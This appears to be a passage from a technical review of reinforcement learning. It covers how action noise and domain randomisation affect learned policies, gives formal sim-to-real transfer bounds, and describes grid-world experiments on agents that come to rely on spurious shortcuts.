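When every route to the goal is risky, noise can make it best to give up the goal altogether. Shani and colleagues built a maze called T-Cliff-Walking in which the agent must go through a narrow passage to reach a goal with a reward of +1, and a fall ends the episode with −1. The first three squares above the cliff also give a tiny reward, totalling at most 0.01 even if the agent stays there forever. With 30% random actions, the best policy is to stay on the near side and never cross.

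### How the entry point matters

In these examples, noise changes the best policy only if the learning method accounts for it. Tabular Q-learning converges to the same values at any exploration rate, provided it visits every state and action often enough. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows this in a similar cliff world with 30% random actions, where the Q-learning agent still walks right above the cliff and the SARSA agent keeps a safe distance. The guarantee is weaker with a neural network, because the noise also changes how often each state appears in the data and so where the network is most accurate.

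*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that SARSA with a fixed $\varepsilon$ converges to the values of the ε-greedy policy, including its random actions. PPO is also on-policy, but the effect is harder to predict because PPO learns how random to be in each state. It could become almost deterministic on the edge squares and stay random elsewhere, which an ε-greedy agent with one fixed $\varepsilon$ cannot do. An entropy bonus works against this, but the 100-point penalty for falling should easily outweigh a small bonus. PPO's own randomness should then distort the best route less than the same average amount of fixed noise.

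If the simulator sometimes replaces the chosen action with a random one, even Q-learning learns the detour. Its target still uses the value of the best next action, but every action on the edge now carries a risk of falling. Shani and colleagues prove that a policy mixed with a share $\alpha$ of random actions in the original task has the same value as the unmixed policy in a second task whose rewards and transitions include the randomness. SARSA with 10% exploration and Q-learning in a simulator with 10% action noise therefore address the same problem.

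The policy that an off-policy learner learns can depend on whether its replay memory stores the action it chose or the action that was executed. Suppose the agent chooses "right" and the noise turns this into "down". If the memory stores "down", Q-learning correctly learns that moving down leads to a fall, and moving right remains safe. If the memory stores "right", Q-learning learns that moving right is sometimes fatal. In one of their methods, Shani and colleagues stored the chosen action so that a deep Q-network would learn the best policy for the noisy task. A designer who wants varied data but the original optimum should store the executed action instead. This works only when the noise amounts to a different action that the agent could have taken. It would not work for a gust of wind that carries the agent three squares, because no available action does that.

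Noise can also vary between episodes. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) uses a cliff grid of the same size, with a penalty of 50 and four kinds of weather. The short route is comparatively safe in clear weather, but ice raises the chance of slipping at six squares near the cliff, which often makes a detour better. The learner has to infer the hazardous region from noisy weather data.

On the textbook grid, suppose that one episode in ten is icy, with 10% action noise, and the others have none. By the estimates in the table above, an agent that can recognise ice gets an average return of about −13.3 by taking the edge when there is no ice and the detour one row up when there is. An agent that cannot recognise ice averages −15.7 if it always takes the edge and −15.1 if it always takes the detour. It should therefore take the detour every time, even though nine episodes in ten carry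 no risk. The average noise across episodes is 1%, just above the threshold.

### Reducing the noise later

Reducing $\varepsilon$ during training can let an agent benefit from exploration and still finish with the noise-free optimum. SARSA converges to the optimal values if it keeps trying every action in every state while its policy gradually becomes greedy. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compared a constant 10% exploration rate on a cliff-walking grid with a rate of $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to a state. Q-learning and all the variants tested earned higher returns with the falling rate because they made fewer random moves as training went on.

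SARSA could take a long time to reach the optimum this way. In the textbook grid, the edge route becomes the better one only when the exploration rate falls below roughly 0.75%, which takes nearly 18,000 visits to a state under the $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$ schedule. An agent that has settled on the detour rarely visits the edge squares, so their exploration rates stay high and the edge continues to look dangerous. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which concerns the limit of unlimited training.

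The designer can also train with constant noise and switch it off at deployment. Shani and colleagues prove that, for ε-greedy noise, a policy that is optimal with a share $\alpha$ of random actions performs at least as well with any smaller share. Without noise, the agent on the middle route would score −15, which is better than its score in training but 2 points below the score of the edge route.

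The guarantee does not extend to Gaussian noise, the usual choice for continuous actions such as motor commands. Shani and colleagues prove that reducing Gaussian noise can make a policy worse. For example, an agent might choose a number and earn a reward only if the result, after noise is added, lands very close to −1 or +1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, the agent should aim for 0, which gives it a chance at both targets. If the noise is then removed, the same policy hits 0 every time and earns nothing. The light-seeking Khepera controller had a similar problem, since it made progress only with doubled noise.

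### Training noise and deployment noise

If a real robot slips on 10% of its steps, the detour is the best route, and taking the edge route is an error caused by training in a simulator with too little noise. Learning the detour is a mistake only if the training noise is above the threshold and the deployment noise is below it. If both are on the same side of the threshold, the same route is best in training and in deployment.

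The two possible mistakes in cliff walking also lose very different amounts of reward. An agent that takes the middle route in a noise-free world loses 2 points, while one that takes the edge in a world with 10% noise loses about 30, scoring about −50 instead of about −20. A designer who is unsure how noisy the real world will be therefore has good reason to err on the side of too much noise. Robot policies that give up some speed for stability can reflect the same calculation. This reasoning depends on the detour losing little reward, though. In T-Cliff-Walking, an agent trained with too much noise loses nearly the whole reward.

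Some experimental evidence supports training with the same kind of noise the agent will face in testing. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents with and without noise and tested them under noisy conditions. Training with noise in the actions or observations lowered the return during training but improved it in tests with the same kind of noise. Training with noise in the environment had no clear benefit in tests with environment noise.

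Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found that agents trained without noise sometimes scored higher in a noisy game than agents trained in that noisy game. They built 60 variations of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, some by adding random noise to the transition probabilities, so that the game could jump to states that the normal rules do not allow. They trained tabular Q-learning and SARSA agents for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over 500 agents. Training without noise gave higher scores in several variations, and this tended to happen when both groups had explored much the same states and actions. When their exploration differed more, training in the noisy game tended to be better.

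These results do not contradict the calculation for cliff walking. No policy can do better in the noisy game than that game's optimal policy, so the agents trained there must have fallen short of it, probably because noise slows learning and 1,000 episodes were not enough. Matching the noise gives the agent the right problem, but a simulator with less noise may still produce a better policy when training time is limited.

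Training on the noisy objective can also work better when learning is difficult. Shani and colleagues tested deep Q-networks on five Atari games in which a wrong move can suddenly end the episode, with 1% random actions in training and 0.1% in evaluation. The version that treated the random actions as part of the task did clearly better in evaluation on two games, scoring 12,846 against 9,049 on River Raid and 2,686 against 1,720 on Frostbite. On Breakout and Q*bert the differences were within the margin of error. One explanation from the theory is that as $\alpha$ increases, the policy moves further from the noise-free optimum, but errors in the value estimates do less damage. An agent that survives longer in training also sees more of the game.

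### The cliff compared with the T-Maze

The PPO agents in the T-Maze kept choosing the right goal on the ice when Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the agents' actions with random ones. That is about 27 times the noise level at which the edge route stops being the best in cliff walking, and also above the estimated level at which the top row becomes the best route. The agents can still choose correctly with this much noise because most slips lose them 0.1 or 0.2 points whichever path they are on. The paths are similarly risky, so noise does little to favour one over another.

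A task that had both a cliff and a shortcut that takes two slips to expose would be much harder to train for. In the invented T-Maze example, location is misleading only after two particular slips in a row. If the maze also had a cliff like the textbook's, keeping the noise below 0.75% would preserve the edge route, but location would then be misleading on only about one visit in 47,000. In such a task, there may be no noise level that is high enough for the agent to learn to remember the colour and low enough to leave the best route unchanged.

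Noise is more likely to discourage a shortcut that fails after one slip, like the clock in Watch the Time. At 0.75% noise, a changed action would put the agent off schedule in about 5% of ten-step episodes. That might be enough for a network to learn from, although the supervised results suggest training could be slow.

The amount of noise can vary by location. In T-Cliff-Walking, Shani and colleagues lowered the share of random actions to 10% in the passage and the two squares around it, and kept it at 30% elsewhere. Their noise-aware agents performed better as a result, but ordinary Q-learning did not. A designer could add heavy noise where slips do little harm and very little near a cliff. The designer would have to know in advance which states are dangerous, and this approach would not help with a shortcut that fails only in those states.

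## Formal results on training across many simulators

In the icy version of cliff walking, the best policy for an agent that could not recognise ice was to take the detour every time. Domain randomisation creates the same problem whenever the simulator draws its settings at the start of an episode and hides them from the agent. Theorists have asked how much return an agent loses by not knowing the settings, and when memory lets it recover that return.

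### The average over simulators

Let $\xi$ stand for a simulator's settings, such as mass and friction, and let $p(\xi)$ be the distribution from which they come. Write $V_\xi^\pi$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the simulator with settings $\xi$. Domain randomisation looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[V_\xi^\pi\right].$$

Training in the nominal simulator maximises $V_\xi^\pi$ for a single $\xi$. The policy that maximises the average of $V_\xi^\pi$ over a range of simulators need not be the best one for any simulator in that range, including the nominal one.

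This example uses invented numbers. A robot pushes a block once per step. The best push has strength 1 in simulator A and strength 3 in simulator B, and the loss is the squared distance from the best push. Both simulators are equally likely. A policy without memory that always pushes with strength $a$ has an average loss per step of

$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(a-3)^2=(a-2)^2+1.$$

It does best to choose 2, which is wrong in both simulators and loses 1 point per step, or 100 points over 100 steps.

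A policy with memory can use the first step to find out which simulator it is in. If it observes only its loss, a push of 2 doesn't help, because the loss is 1 in both simulators. A push of 2.1 loses 1.21 in A and 0.81 in B, so the policy can tell them apart. It then pushes with strength 1 in A or 3 in B and loses nothing, so its total loss over 100 steps is about 1. With noisy measurements, it would need a test push further from 2 or several test pushes.

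The memoryless policy would lose nothing on a robot whose true best push is 2, because the errors on either side balance. They no longer balance if pushing too hard is penalised ten times as heavily as pushing too gently, because the block may fall off the table. The best fixed push then drops to about 1.18, and that robot loses 0.67 points per step. This policy is conservative, and Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that wide randomisation can produce such a policy even when the robot matches the nominal simulator.

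### How much return the agent loses

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analyse the problem as a latent Markov decision process. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks one of $M$ Markov decision processes at random, and the agent acts in it for $H$ steps without knowing which one it is. The real world is one of the $M$. The loss that matters is the sim-to-real gap,

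$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^*_{\text{real}}-V^\pi_{\text{real}},$$

where $V^*_{\text{real}}$ is the return of the best policy for the real world. Each step earns at most 1 point, so the gap cannot exceed $H$.

Their main result is that the gap is $o(H)$, meaning that the loss per step tends to zero as the task gets longer. The exact rate depends on how easily the agent can distinguish the simulators:

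- If every two simulators differ by at least a fixed amount in the outcome of some action in some state, the gap grows no faster than $\log^3 H$.
- Without that condition, it grows no faster than $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$, where $D$ is a limit on the time needed to get from any state to any other.
- No policy can do better than order $\sqrt{DMH}$ on every set of simulators, so the growth with $\sqrt H$ is unavoidable.

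The proof compares the trained policy with a base policy, so it does not require knowing what the trained policy does. Suppose the base policy has a gap of at most $C$ in every simulator. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average gap is also at most $C$, and its gaps across the $M$ simulators sum to at most $MC$. No gap is negative, so the gap in any one simulator is at most $MC$. When the simulators are easy to distinguish, the base policy visits the most informative states, rules out simulators until one remains, and then follows the best policy for that one. When they are hard to distinguish, Chen and colleagues use a learning algorithm that keeps improving during the episode as the base policy. Mistaking one simulator for a very similar one loses little return per step, so the total gap can still stay near $\sqrt H$.

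The guarantee depends on the policy having memory. In the pushing example, the memoryless policy lost 1 point at every step, so its total loss grew in proportion to $H$. Lee notes that the history must also contain informative measurements and that training must teach the policy to use them.

The agent must also be able to recover from its mistakes, which the limit $D$ ensures. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it, and only one leads to any reward. If the rewarding door differs between simulators, every policy loses at least half the available reward in one of them, and memory doesn't help because the agent can't go back once it learns which door was right. Chen and colleagues prove that without the limit the gap can be proportional to $H$. The guarantee would therefore not cover T-Cliff-Walking, where a fall ends the episode.

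Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound may be too loose to be useful for tasks of ordinary length. With ten simulators, $D=10$ and the unstated constant set to 1, the second bound drops below the trivial limit of $H$ only after about 1.7 million steps. Real policies could do much better than the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) reduces the $\log^3 H$ factor in the first bound to $\log H$. The bound still grows with $M^3$, so doubling the number of simulators makes it about eight times larger. The paper also proves that a distribution fitted to recordings from the real system converges on the true settings, provided the recordings contain enough information to identify them. Recordings of a robot that keeps to its usual route might not contain enough, in which case the fit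 can only narrow the settings down to those that fit the recordings equally well.

### When accurate simulators are rare

Most simulator settings are continuous, so a random draw almost never matches the real world exactly. Chen and colleagues handle this by assuming that the trained policy's return changes smoothly between simulators close to the real one. Their bound then has the form

$$\frac{\text{a term of order }\sqrt H}{\nu_\epsilon}+L\epsilon,$$

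up to logarithmic factors. Here $\nu_\epsilon$ is the probability of drawing a simulator within distance $\epsilon$ of the real world, and $L$ limits how fast the return changes with that distance.

Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, object that under uniform sampling $\nu_\epsilon$ is exponentially small in the number of settings. Suppose a simulator is accurate only if each setting falls within the right tenth of its range. With three independent settings, one draw in a thousand is accurate. With the 95 quantities that Peng and colleagues randomised, the probability is $10^{-95}$, which makes the bound useless.

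The objection is decisive against the bound but weaker against the method, since policies trained with dozens of randomised quantities have worked on robots. Many settings may hardly affect the return. The distance between simulators can give those settings little weight, so that a draw has to get far fewer settings right.

Hu and colleagues propose training for the worst case instead of the average. In terms of return, the policy solves

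$$\min_\pi\max_\xi\left[V_\xi^*-V_\xi^\pi\right].$$

The bracket is the gap between the policy's performance and the best achievable performance in the same simulator, so a simulator doesn't dominate training merely because it is difficult. If a base policy has a gap of at most $C$ in every simulator, then so does the worst-case policy. Because the real world is one of those simulators, the bound applies there too, and it no longer depends on how often a random draw comes close to the real world.

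Hu and colleagues prove a gap of order $\sqrt{\delta H}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ measures the complexity of the set of simulators. The result allows continuous actions and noisy, partial observations, but it applies only to linear systems with Gaussian noise. The real system must also be stable without control, which excludes a pole balanced on its end. The policy again needs memory. They also prove that a gap of order $\sqrt H$ is unavoidable here too.

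Worst-case training ignores how likely each simulator is, which can raise the average loss. Suppose the pushing example has its original symmetric loss and simulator A makes up 90% of episodes. The memoryless policy with the lowest average loss pushes with strength 1.2. Its loss per step is 0.04 in A and 3.24 in B, for a weighted average of 0.36. The worst-case policy still pushes with strength 2, and its loss per step is 1 in both simulators, so its average is also 1.

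Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the rare failures are. *SPiDR* (2025) considers tasks with a limit on unsafe behaviour and shows that an agent can stay within the limit on average across randomised simulators yet exceed it on the real system. It proposes training with a pessimistic estimate of how unsafe the agent's behaviour will be on the real system.

### Linear systems

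*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) remarks that known bounds on the gap under domain randomisation assume a finite set of actions, while most robots have continuous ones. Linear quadratic control is an exception. In this standard problem the state follows

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ is noise. The cost is a weighted sum of squares of the state and the action, and the controller sets $u_t=Kx_t$, so it has no memory.

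Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, suppose that the designer runs $N$ experiments on the real system, estimates its settings, and then trains on systems drawn from around the estimate. Apart from terms that depend on the confidence level or shrink faster with $N$, they bound the excess cost on the real system by

$$\frac{8\,\mathrm{tr}(SF^{-1})}{N}+2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma S).$$

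Here $S$ measures how sensitive the cost is to errors in the settings, $F$ measures the information in each experiment, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the randomised settings. The second term is the penalty for randomising, and it quadruples when the width of every range doubles.

Fujinami and colleagues therefore narrow the range as data accumulate. They draw settings uniformly from a confidence region around the estimate, so both terms shrink in proportion to $1/N$. That is the best possible rate, and a designer who treats the estimate as exact also achieves it. Their bound for worst-case control shrinks at the same rate but has a larger leading term. They conjecture that this difference is real and not a weakness of the proof.

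With little data, a controller designed as if the estimate were exact can fail to stabilise the real system. In one example, the state is a single number that grows by a factor of $a=1.05$ per step without control, and the cost function penalises control heavily. If the designer estimates $a$ as 1.01, the optimal controller for that estimate reduces the growth factor by only about 0.042. The real state therefore still grows by about 0.8% per step, and the long-run cost is infinite.

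An extension of this example, which does not come from the paper, illustrates the effect of randomisation. If the costs stay the same and the designer trains on two equally likely systems, with $a=0.97$ and $a=1.05$, the controller with the lowest average cost reduces the factor by about 0.091.

| System | Lowest possible cost | Controller tuned to 1.01 | Controller trained on both 0.97 and 1.05 |
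|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.97$ | 13.9 | 20.1 | 40.8 |
| $a=1.01$ | 43.9 | 43.9 | 59.7 |
| $a=1.05$ | 112.4 | infinite | 115.6 |

The randomised controller is conservative. Its cost is 36% above the optimum on the nominal system and almost three times the optimum on the easiest one, but within 3% of the optimum on the hardest system, where the nominal controller fails altogether.

The formal bound does not cover a range this wide, because it requires the randomised systems to differ by less than a threshold, about $2\times10^{-13}$ in this example. Fujinami and colleagues stress that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and their simulations suggest that the benefit extends far beyond them. Across 500 runs on a system with three state variables, randomised and worst-case controllers both stabilised the system after fewer experiments than controllers designed as if the estimate were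 exact. With more data, the randomised controllers improved faster than the worst-case ones.

An infinite cost in any one simulator makes the average infinite too, so minimising the average requires a controller that stabilises every system in training. This may be impossible without memory. Suppose the state grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step and the designer doesn't know whether a positive action raises or lowers it. Any fixed $K$ that stabilises one version makes the state grow faster in the other. A policy with memory can use the effect of its first action to work out the direction and then choose the right controller.

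Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, avoid this difficulty by assuming that one memoryless controller can stabilise all the systems. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) instead lets the action depend on a weighted sum of recent measurements. It gives examples in which this short memory makes it easier to stabilise several systems with one policy. (It could not solve the example with the unknown direction, which needs a policy that switches between controllers.)

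Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the best average performance across simulators. This assumption now has some justification for linear systems. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that gradient descent reaches the best memoryless controller for a finite sample of systems. The paper on policies with memory proves a similar result when the systems are not too different. Neither result covers a neural network trained with PPO.

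### Robustness from random behaviour

A designer can also get some robustness without varying the simulator. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus for unpredictable actions, so that it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy of the policy's choice and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that maximising this objective with a suitable reward also maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of altered transition rules.

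The set limits the average change in transitions along the policy's own trajectories, so an adversary can change them drastically in a few states or slightly in many. With discrete actions, this limit is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 100 steps has an entropy of 100 bits. A deterministic policy has zero entropy, so this lower bound guarantees it no robustness.

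Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal and added an obstacle only at test time. Standard training produced a single route, on which the puck almost always hit the obstacle, whereas maximum-entropy training produced many routes and the puck often got past. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Both policies worked with small displacements, only the maximum-entropy policy worked at 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither worked beyond that.

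A maximum-entropy agent can also learn where randomness is safe. In a navigation task with costly regions near the start, its policy was nearly deterministic while passing them and became more random later. Adding fixed Gaussian noise to the standard policy could also get it around a new obstacle, but only by sending it into the costly regions.

The theorem has important limits. The guarantee for a reward $r$ applies when the agent trains on a different, more pessimistic reward,

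$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r+\mathcal H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

which requires $r$ to be positive. The second term measures the randomness of the transitions and can be hard to estimate unless it is the same everywhere. The set of altered transition rules also differs from the sets that engineers normally use in robust control, and Eysenbach and Levine say that the method may not be robust over those. In their experiments, only relatively large entropy bonuses gave much protection.

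An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves a more general result about uncertain rewards. For any set of reward functions, there is a single reward whose maximum-entropy policy is optimal in the worst case over that set. But the proof constructs this reward from the optimal worst-case policy, so a designer would need to find that policy first.

### Equal returns from different features

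All these theorems bound the return that a policy loses, but policies that use different features can earn the same return. Suppose a designer randomises the physics of CoinRun but leaves the coin at the right-hand end of every level. A policy that ignores the coin and runs to the end can be optimal in every simulator, so its gap is zero. The guarantee doesn't apply to a level with the coin somewhere else, because that level is outside the training set. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim of domain randomisation as making the training distribution broad enough to include the real world. For a spurious feature, that means including simulators in which the feature is misleading.

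Including a few of them may not be enough, because rare simulators are as weak a training signal as rare slips. Suppose there are 100 versions of the T-Maze, and ice carries the agent across to the other path in only one. With the scores from the earlier T-Maze example, a policy that relies on location loses 1.6 points in that version and nothing in the other 99, so its average loss is only 0.016. An exactly optimal policy would remember the colour. But if training stops within $\eta$ of the best average, the bound on the gap in any one simulator rises from $MC$ to $M(C+\eta)$. With $M=100$ and $\eta=0.016$, this bound allows the entire 1.6-point loss.

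A policy with memory can rely on a new spurious feature, because it can identify the simulator by anything that differs between simulators. If the designer always pairs dark floors with low friction, the policy can infer friction from colour and never learn to detect slipping. This doesn't lower its return in any training simulator, but the policy will misjudge a dark floor that isn't slippery. Drawing colour and friction independently removes this cue, so the policy has to infer friction from how the robot moves.

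## Controlled experiments in grid worlds

Suau and colleagues used the Frozen T-Maze and two other small grid worlds to test whether a trained network drops a variable that its policy has made redundant, and whether noise makes the network keep it. The formal results leave both questions open. They trained PPO and DQN agents, pausing at intervals to measure the return on both the original grid and a variant that forces the agent off its usual path, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

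### Two more grids

In the T-Maze, the variant is the patch of ice that carries the agent between the upper and lower paths. The other two grids use the same design with different variables.

In Key2Door, the agent must carry a key along a corridor from the left end to a door at the right end. It observes only its current location, so it must infer from its past locations whether it has the key. In training it always starts at the first cell on the left. An agent that takes the shortest route therefore has the key whenever it is in the third cell or beyond, and no longer needs to remember its past locations. In the variant, it starts at the second-to-last cell without the key. It should go back for the key, but an agent that relies only on its current location goes straight to the door.

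Diversion has two rows and seven columns, and the agent observes both its row and its column. The best route stays in the top row, so once the agent has learned it, the column alone is enough to choose every action. In the variant, a diversion sign in the middle forces the agent down to the bottom row. Suau and colleagues included this grid because it requires no memory, so an agent that fails here has ignored information in its current observation.

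The networks were small, with two layers of 128 units. For tasks that needed memory, the input was a stack of recent observations (the last ten steps in the T-Maze). Because the signal was still in the input as a number, the agents only had to keep using it and never had to learn to store it.

### What happened without added noise

In all three grids, PPO's return in the variant first rose with its return in training, then began to fall once the agent had settled on one route.

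The agents learned behaviour that worked off the usual path and later lost it while continuing to solve the original task, as expected under policy confounding. If the variants had simply been too hard for these networks, the return on them would have stayed low throughout. An engineer who looked only at the training return would not have noticed the problem.

DQN continued to do well in both versions of each grid long after it had found the best route. But PPO and DQN differ in many ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that older data was the reason. Changing only the size of DQN's replay memory is a cleaner test. DQN did well on the ice when the memory held 100,000 steps, but its return there fell during training when the memory held 10,000. Memory size also affected the results in Key2Door and Diversion.

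The training schedule helps to explain this. DQN began with entirely random actions, and its exploration rate fell to zero over the first 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, a memory of 10,000 steps held only data collected after exploration had ended. The larger memory could hold the whole run of 100,000 steps, including the exploration period. Old, varied data therefore protected DQN, and an off-policy agent that discards such data is also vulnerable.

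### Adding noise

Suau and colleagues then added randomness to the two setups that had failed. For DQN with the small memory, they stopped the exploration rate at 0.1 instead of letting it fall to zero. For PPO, they had the environment replace 20% of the agent's actions with random ones.

Both changes worked in the T-Maze. The small-memory DQN agents coped with the ice, and PPO's return on the ice no longer fell after the agent had found the best route. Noise also improved results in Diversion, but it did not help in Key2Door.

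The grids differ in how many wrong moves the agent has to make before the shortcut misleads it. In Diversion, a single downward move puts the agent in the bottom row. In the T-Maze, the agent needs two wrong moves in the same direction to cross between the paths. In Key2Door, it has to travel almost the entire corridor away from the key it is trying to fetch.

These experiments used only one noise level per algorithm, so they don't show how little noise would have been enough in the T-Maze or whether much more noise would have worked in Key2Door.

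### Why noise failed in Key2Door

Suau later published figures on how often an agent reaches the door end without the key, and these suggest an explanation. In his version of the corridor, the cells are numbered 0 to 6, the agent starts at cell 2, and moving right from cell 6 takes it to the door. He also calculated the value of each action at cell 6. Reaching the door without the key earns nothing, so an agent that notices it has no key gains the full value of turning left. Multiplying that gain by the share of visits without the key gives the average benefit of paying attention to the key at that cell.

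| Chance of taking the better action | Visits to cell 6 without the key | Gain from turning back on those visits | Average gain per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| 60% | 6.9% | 0.274 | 0.019 |
| 70% | 1.8% | 0.504 | 0.009 |
| 80% | 0.3% | 0.664 | 0.002 |
| 90% | under 0.05% | 0.759 | under 0.0004 |

An agent that moves at random often reaches the door without the key, but turning back is worth little to it because it will probably wander for a long time before it brings the key to the door. A skilled agent would gain a lot by turning back, but it almost never arrives without the key. The average benefit of turning back is therefore highest for agents of intermediate skill, where it is still only about twice the 0.01 penalty for a single step, and it falls nearly to zero as the agent improves further. PPO's return in the variant also rose and then fell.

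The bottom row of the table is the relevant one for the noise experiment. With two actions and 20% of its choices replaced at random, the agent still takes the better action 90% of the time, because half of the random replacements are the better action. To get from cell 2 to cell 6 without the key, the agent needs at least four wrong moves. Four in a row have a probability of $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. An episode takes about nine steps, so in a run of 100,000 steps the agent would reach cell 6 without the key, the situation it needed to learn about, only once or twice.

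This explanation is an inference, because it combines two versions of Key2Door. The noise failed in the 2024 version, where the agent starts at the first cell and cannot see whether it has the key. The figures come from the 2025 version, where the agent starts further along and can see whether it has the key. Both differences should make the 2024 version harder, because an agent that starts closer to the key is even less likely to reach the door without it, and a hidden key is harder to take into account. But Suau and colleagues did not report how often their noisy agents reached the door end without the key, which would have tested the explanation directly.

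DQN's results offer some further support. It succeeded in the Key2Door variant with the large memory, so the network was capable of learning the task. If the exploration rate fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps, about 10,000 of the 100,000 actions in that memory were random, the same proportion as with a constant exploration rate of 0.1. But the early random actions came in long runs, which can take an agent all the way to the door without the key. Isolated random moves can't do this, because the agent corrects each one before the next occurs.

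Agents can sometimes learn from rare examples, though. Suau later changed how PPO scales its updates and trained agents that kept using the key without any added noise. The number of examples an agent needs depends partly on how much its learning algorithm updates on each one.

### Producing the cases that break the correlation

Whether training removes a shortcut therefore depends on how often it includes cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The amount of noise matters only through its effect on how often these cases occur.

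In Key2Door, randomising the starting cell makes a skilled agent visit cell 6 without the key far more often than action noise does. Suppose the designer adds no action noise and draws the starting cell at random from all seven cells. One episode in seven then begins at cell 6 without the key. A skilled agent also passes through cell 6 with the key once per episode, so it lacks the key on one visit in eight, or 12.5%. That share doesn't shrink as the agent improves. Under 20% action noise, the share was below 0.05%.

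Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, reached a similar conclusion in a different kind of grid world. Their agent collects food, which raises its health, and keys, which open chests. A linear model infers causal relationships from the agent's experience. In two of the three grids, the agent usually has a key by the time it eats, so the model identifies keys as a cause of health.

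Random actions rarely corrected this mistake, even though a random policy can produce any sequence of actions. To correct it, the agent has to collect a key, use it up on a chest and only then eat. Volodin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a chain of $n$ states in which one of two actions always returns the agent to the start. A random policy reaches the end with probability on the order of $1/2^n$, about one in a thousand for ten states and one in a million for twenty. They therefore trained a PPO agent with a reward for producing observations that contradict the current model. Fitting the model to this agent's data identified the correct cause much more often.

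Their grids also show that randomising a layout isn't enough by itself. In one grid, the items appeared in random places, and the learner found the right causes from random behaviour alone. Another grid was also random, but food always appeared close to a key and the chest was far away. Nearly all of its layouts preserved the misleading correlation, and the learner never found the correct model without the special reward.

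However, this evidence comes from experiments in which Volodin and colleagues made the true cause unreliable by sometimes showing food where there was none, which made the key a relatively attractive predictor. They point out that if the true feature in their chain example were perfectly reliable, a single visit to the end would be enough for the best-fitting model to prefer it. A neural network may need many more visits to reach that fit, as the supervised results on slow learning suggest.

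### How large a share is enough?

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied this share directly, although in a very different setting. The study used reinforcement learning to train a language model that can search the web or run Python code. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half were mathematical. In the basic setup, every factual question ended with a formatting instruction, and no mathematical question did. The instruction has nothing to do with whether a search is useful. The researchers then added it to mathematical test questions and measured how much more often the model searched the web.

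| Share of the instruction's appearances that fit the shortcut | Increase in searches on hard mathematics questions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

Models still relied on the shortcut when 20% of their training cases contradicted it, but largely did not at 30%. Yang and colleagues describe this as a possible threshold but leave open whether it holds for other cues or larger training runs. They trained only one model per setting, so the exact percentage at which reliance drops is uncertain.

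The 30% figure does not carry over to the grid worlds. In the T-Maze, 20% action noise was enough to keep PPO using the colour, even though the earlier invented example put the share of misleading visits at only about 1.5%. Part of the difference is probably due to how much reward an error loses, since it takes more contradicting cases to make a shortcut unattractive when relying on it loses little. In the T-Maze, following the wrong path to its goal turns a positive return into a negative one. The language model was rewarded only for its final answer, so an unnecessary search did not reduce its reward as long as the answer was correct.

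### Measuring reliance by changing the input

Switching the remembered signal from green to purple shows whether the T-Maze agents had really stopped using the colour. Suau and colleagues made the switch for each cell and compared the action probabilities before and after it, $p$ and $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. For example, if the network assigns 97% to "up" and 1% to each of the other three actions, and changing the colour reduces "up" to 96% and raises "down" to 2%, the divergence is about 0.003. If the change instead swaps the original probabilities of "up" and "down", the divergence is about 4.4.

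Suau and colleagues repeated this at four points in training:

- Before training, the colour had almost no effect, with divergences of the order of one in a million.
- After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right cell, towards the goals.
- After 30,000 steps, its effect in that cell had weakened.
- After 100,000 steps, the effect there was gone, but the colour had become increasingly important at the starting cell.

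At first, the agent checked the colour when it had to choose a goal. Later, it used the colour to choose a path, and the path then determined the goal.

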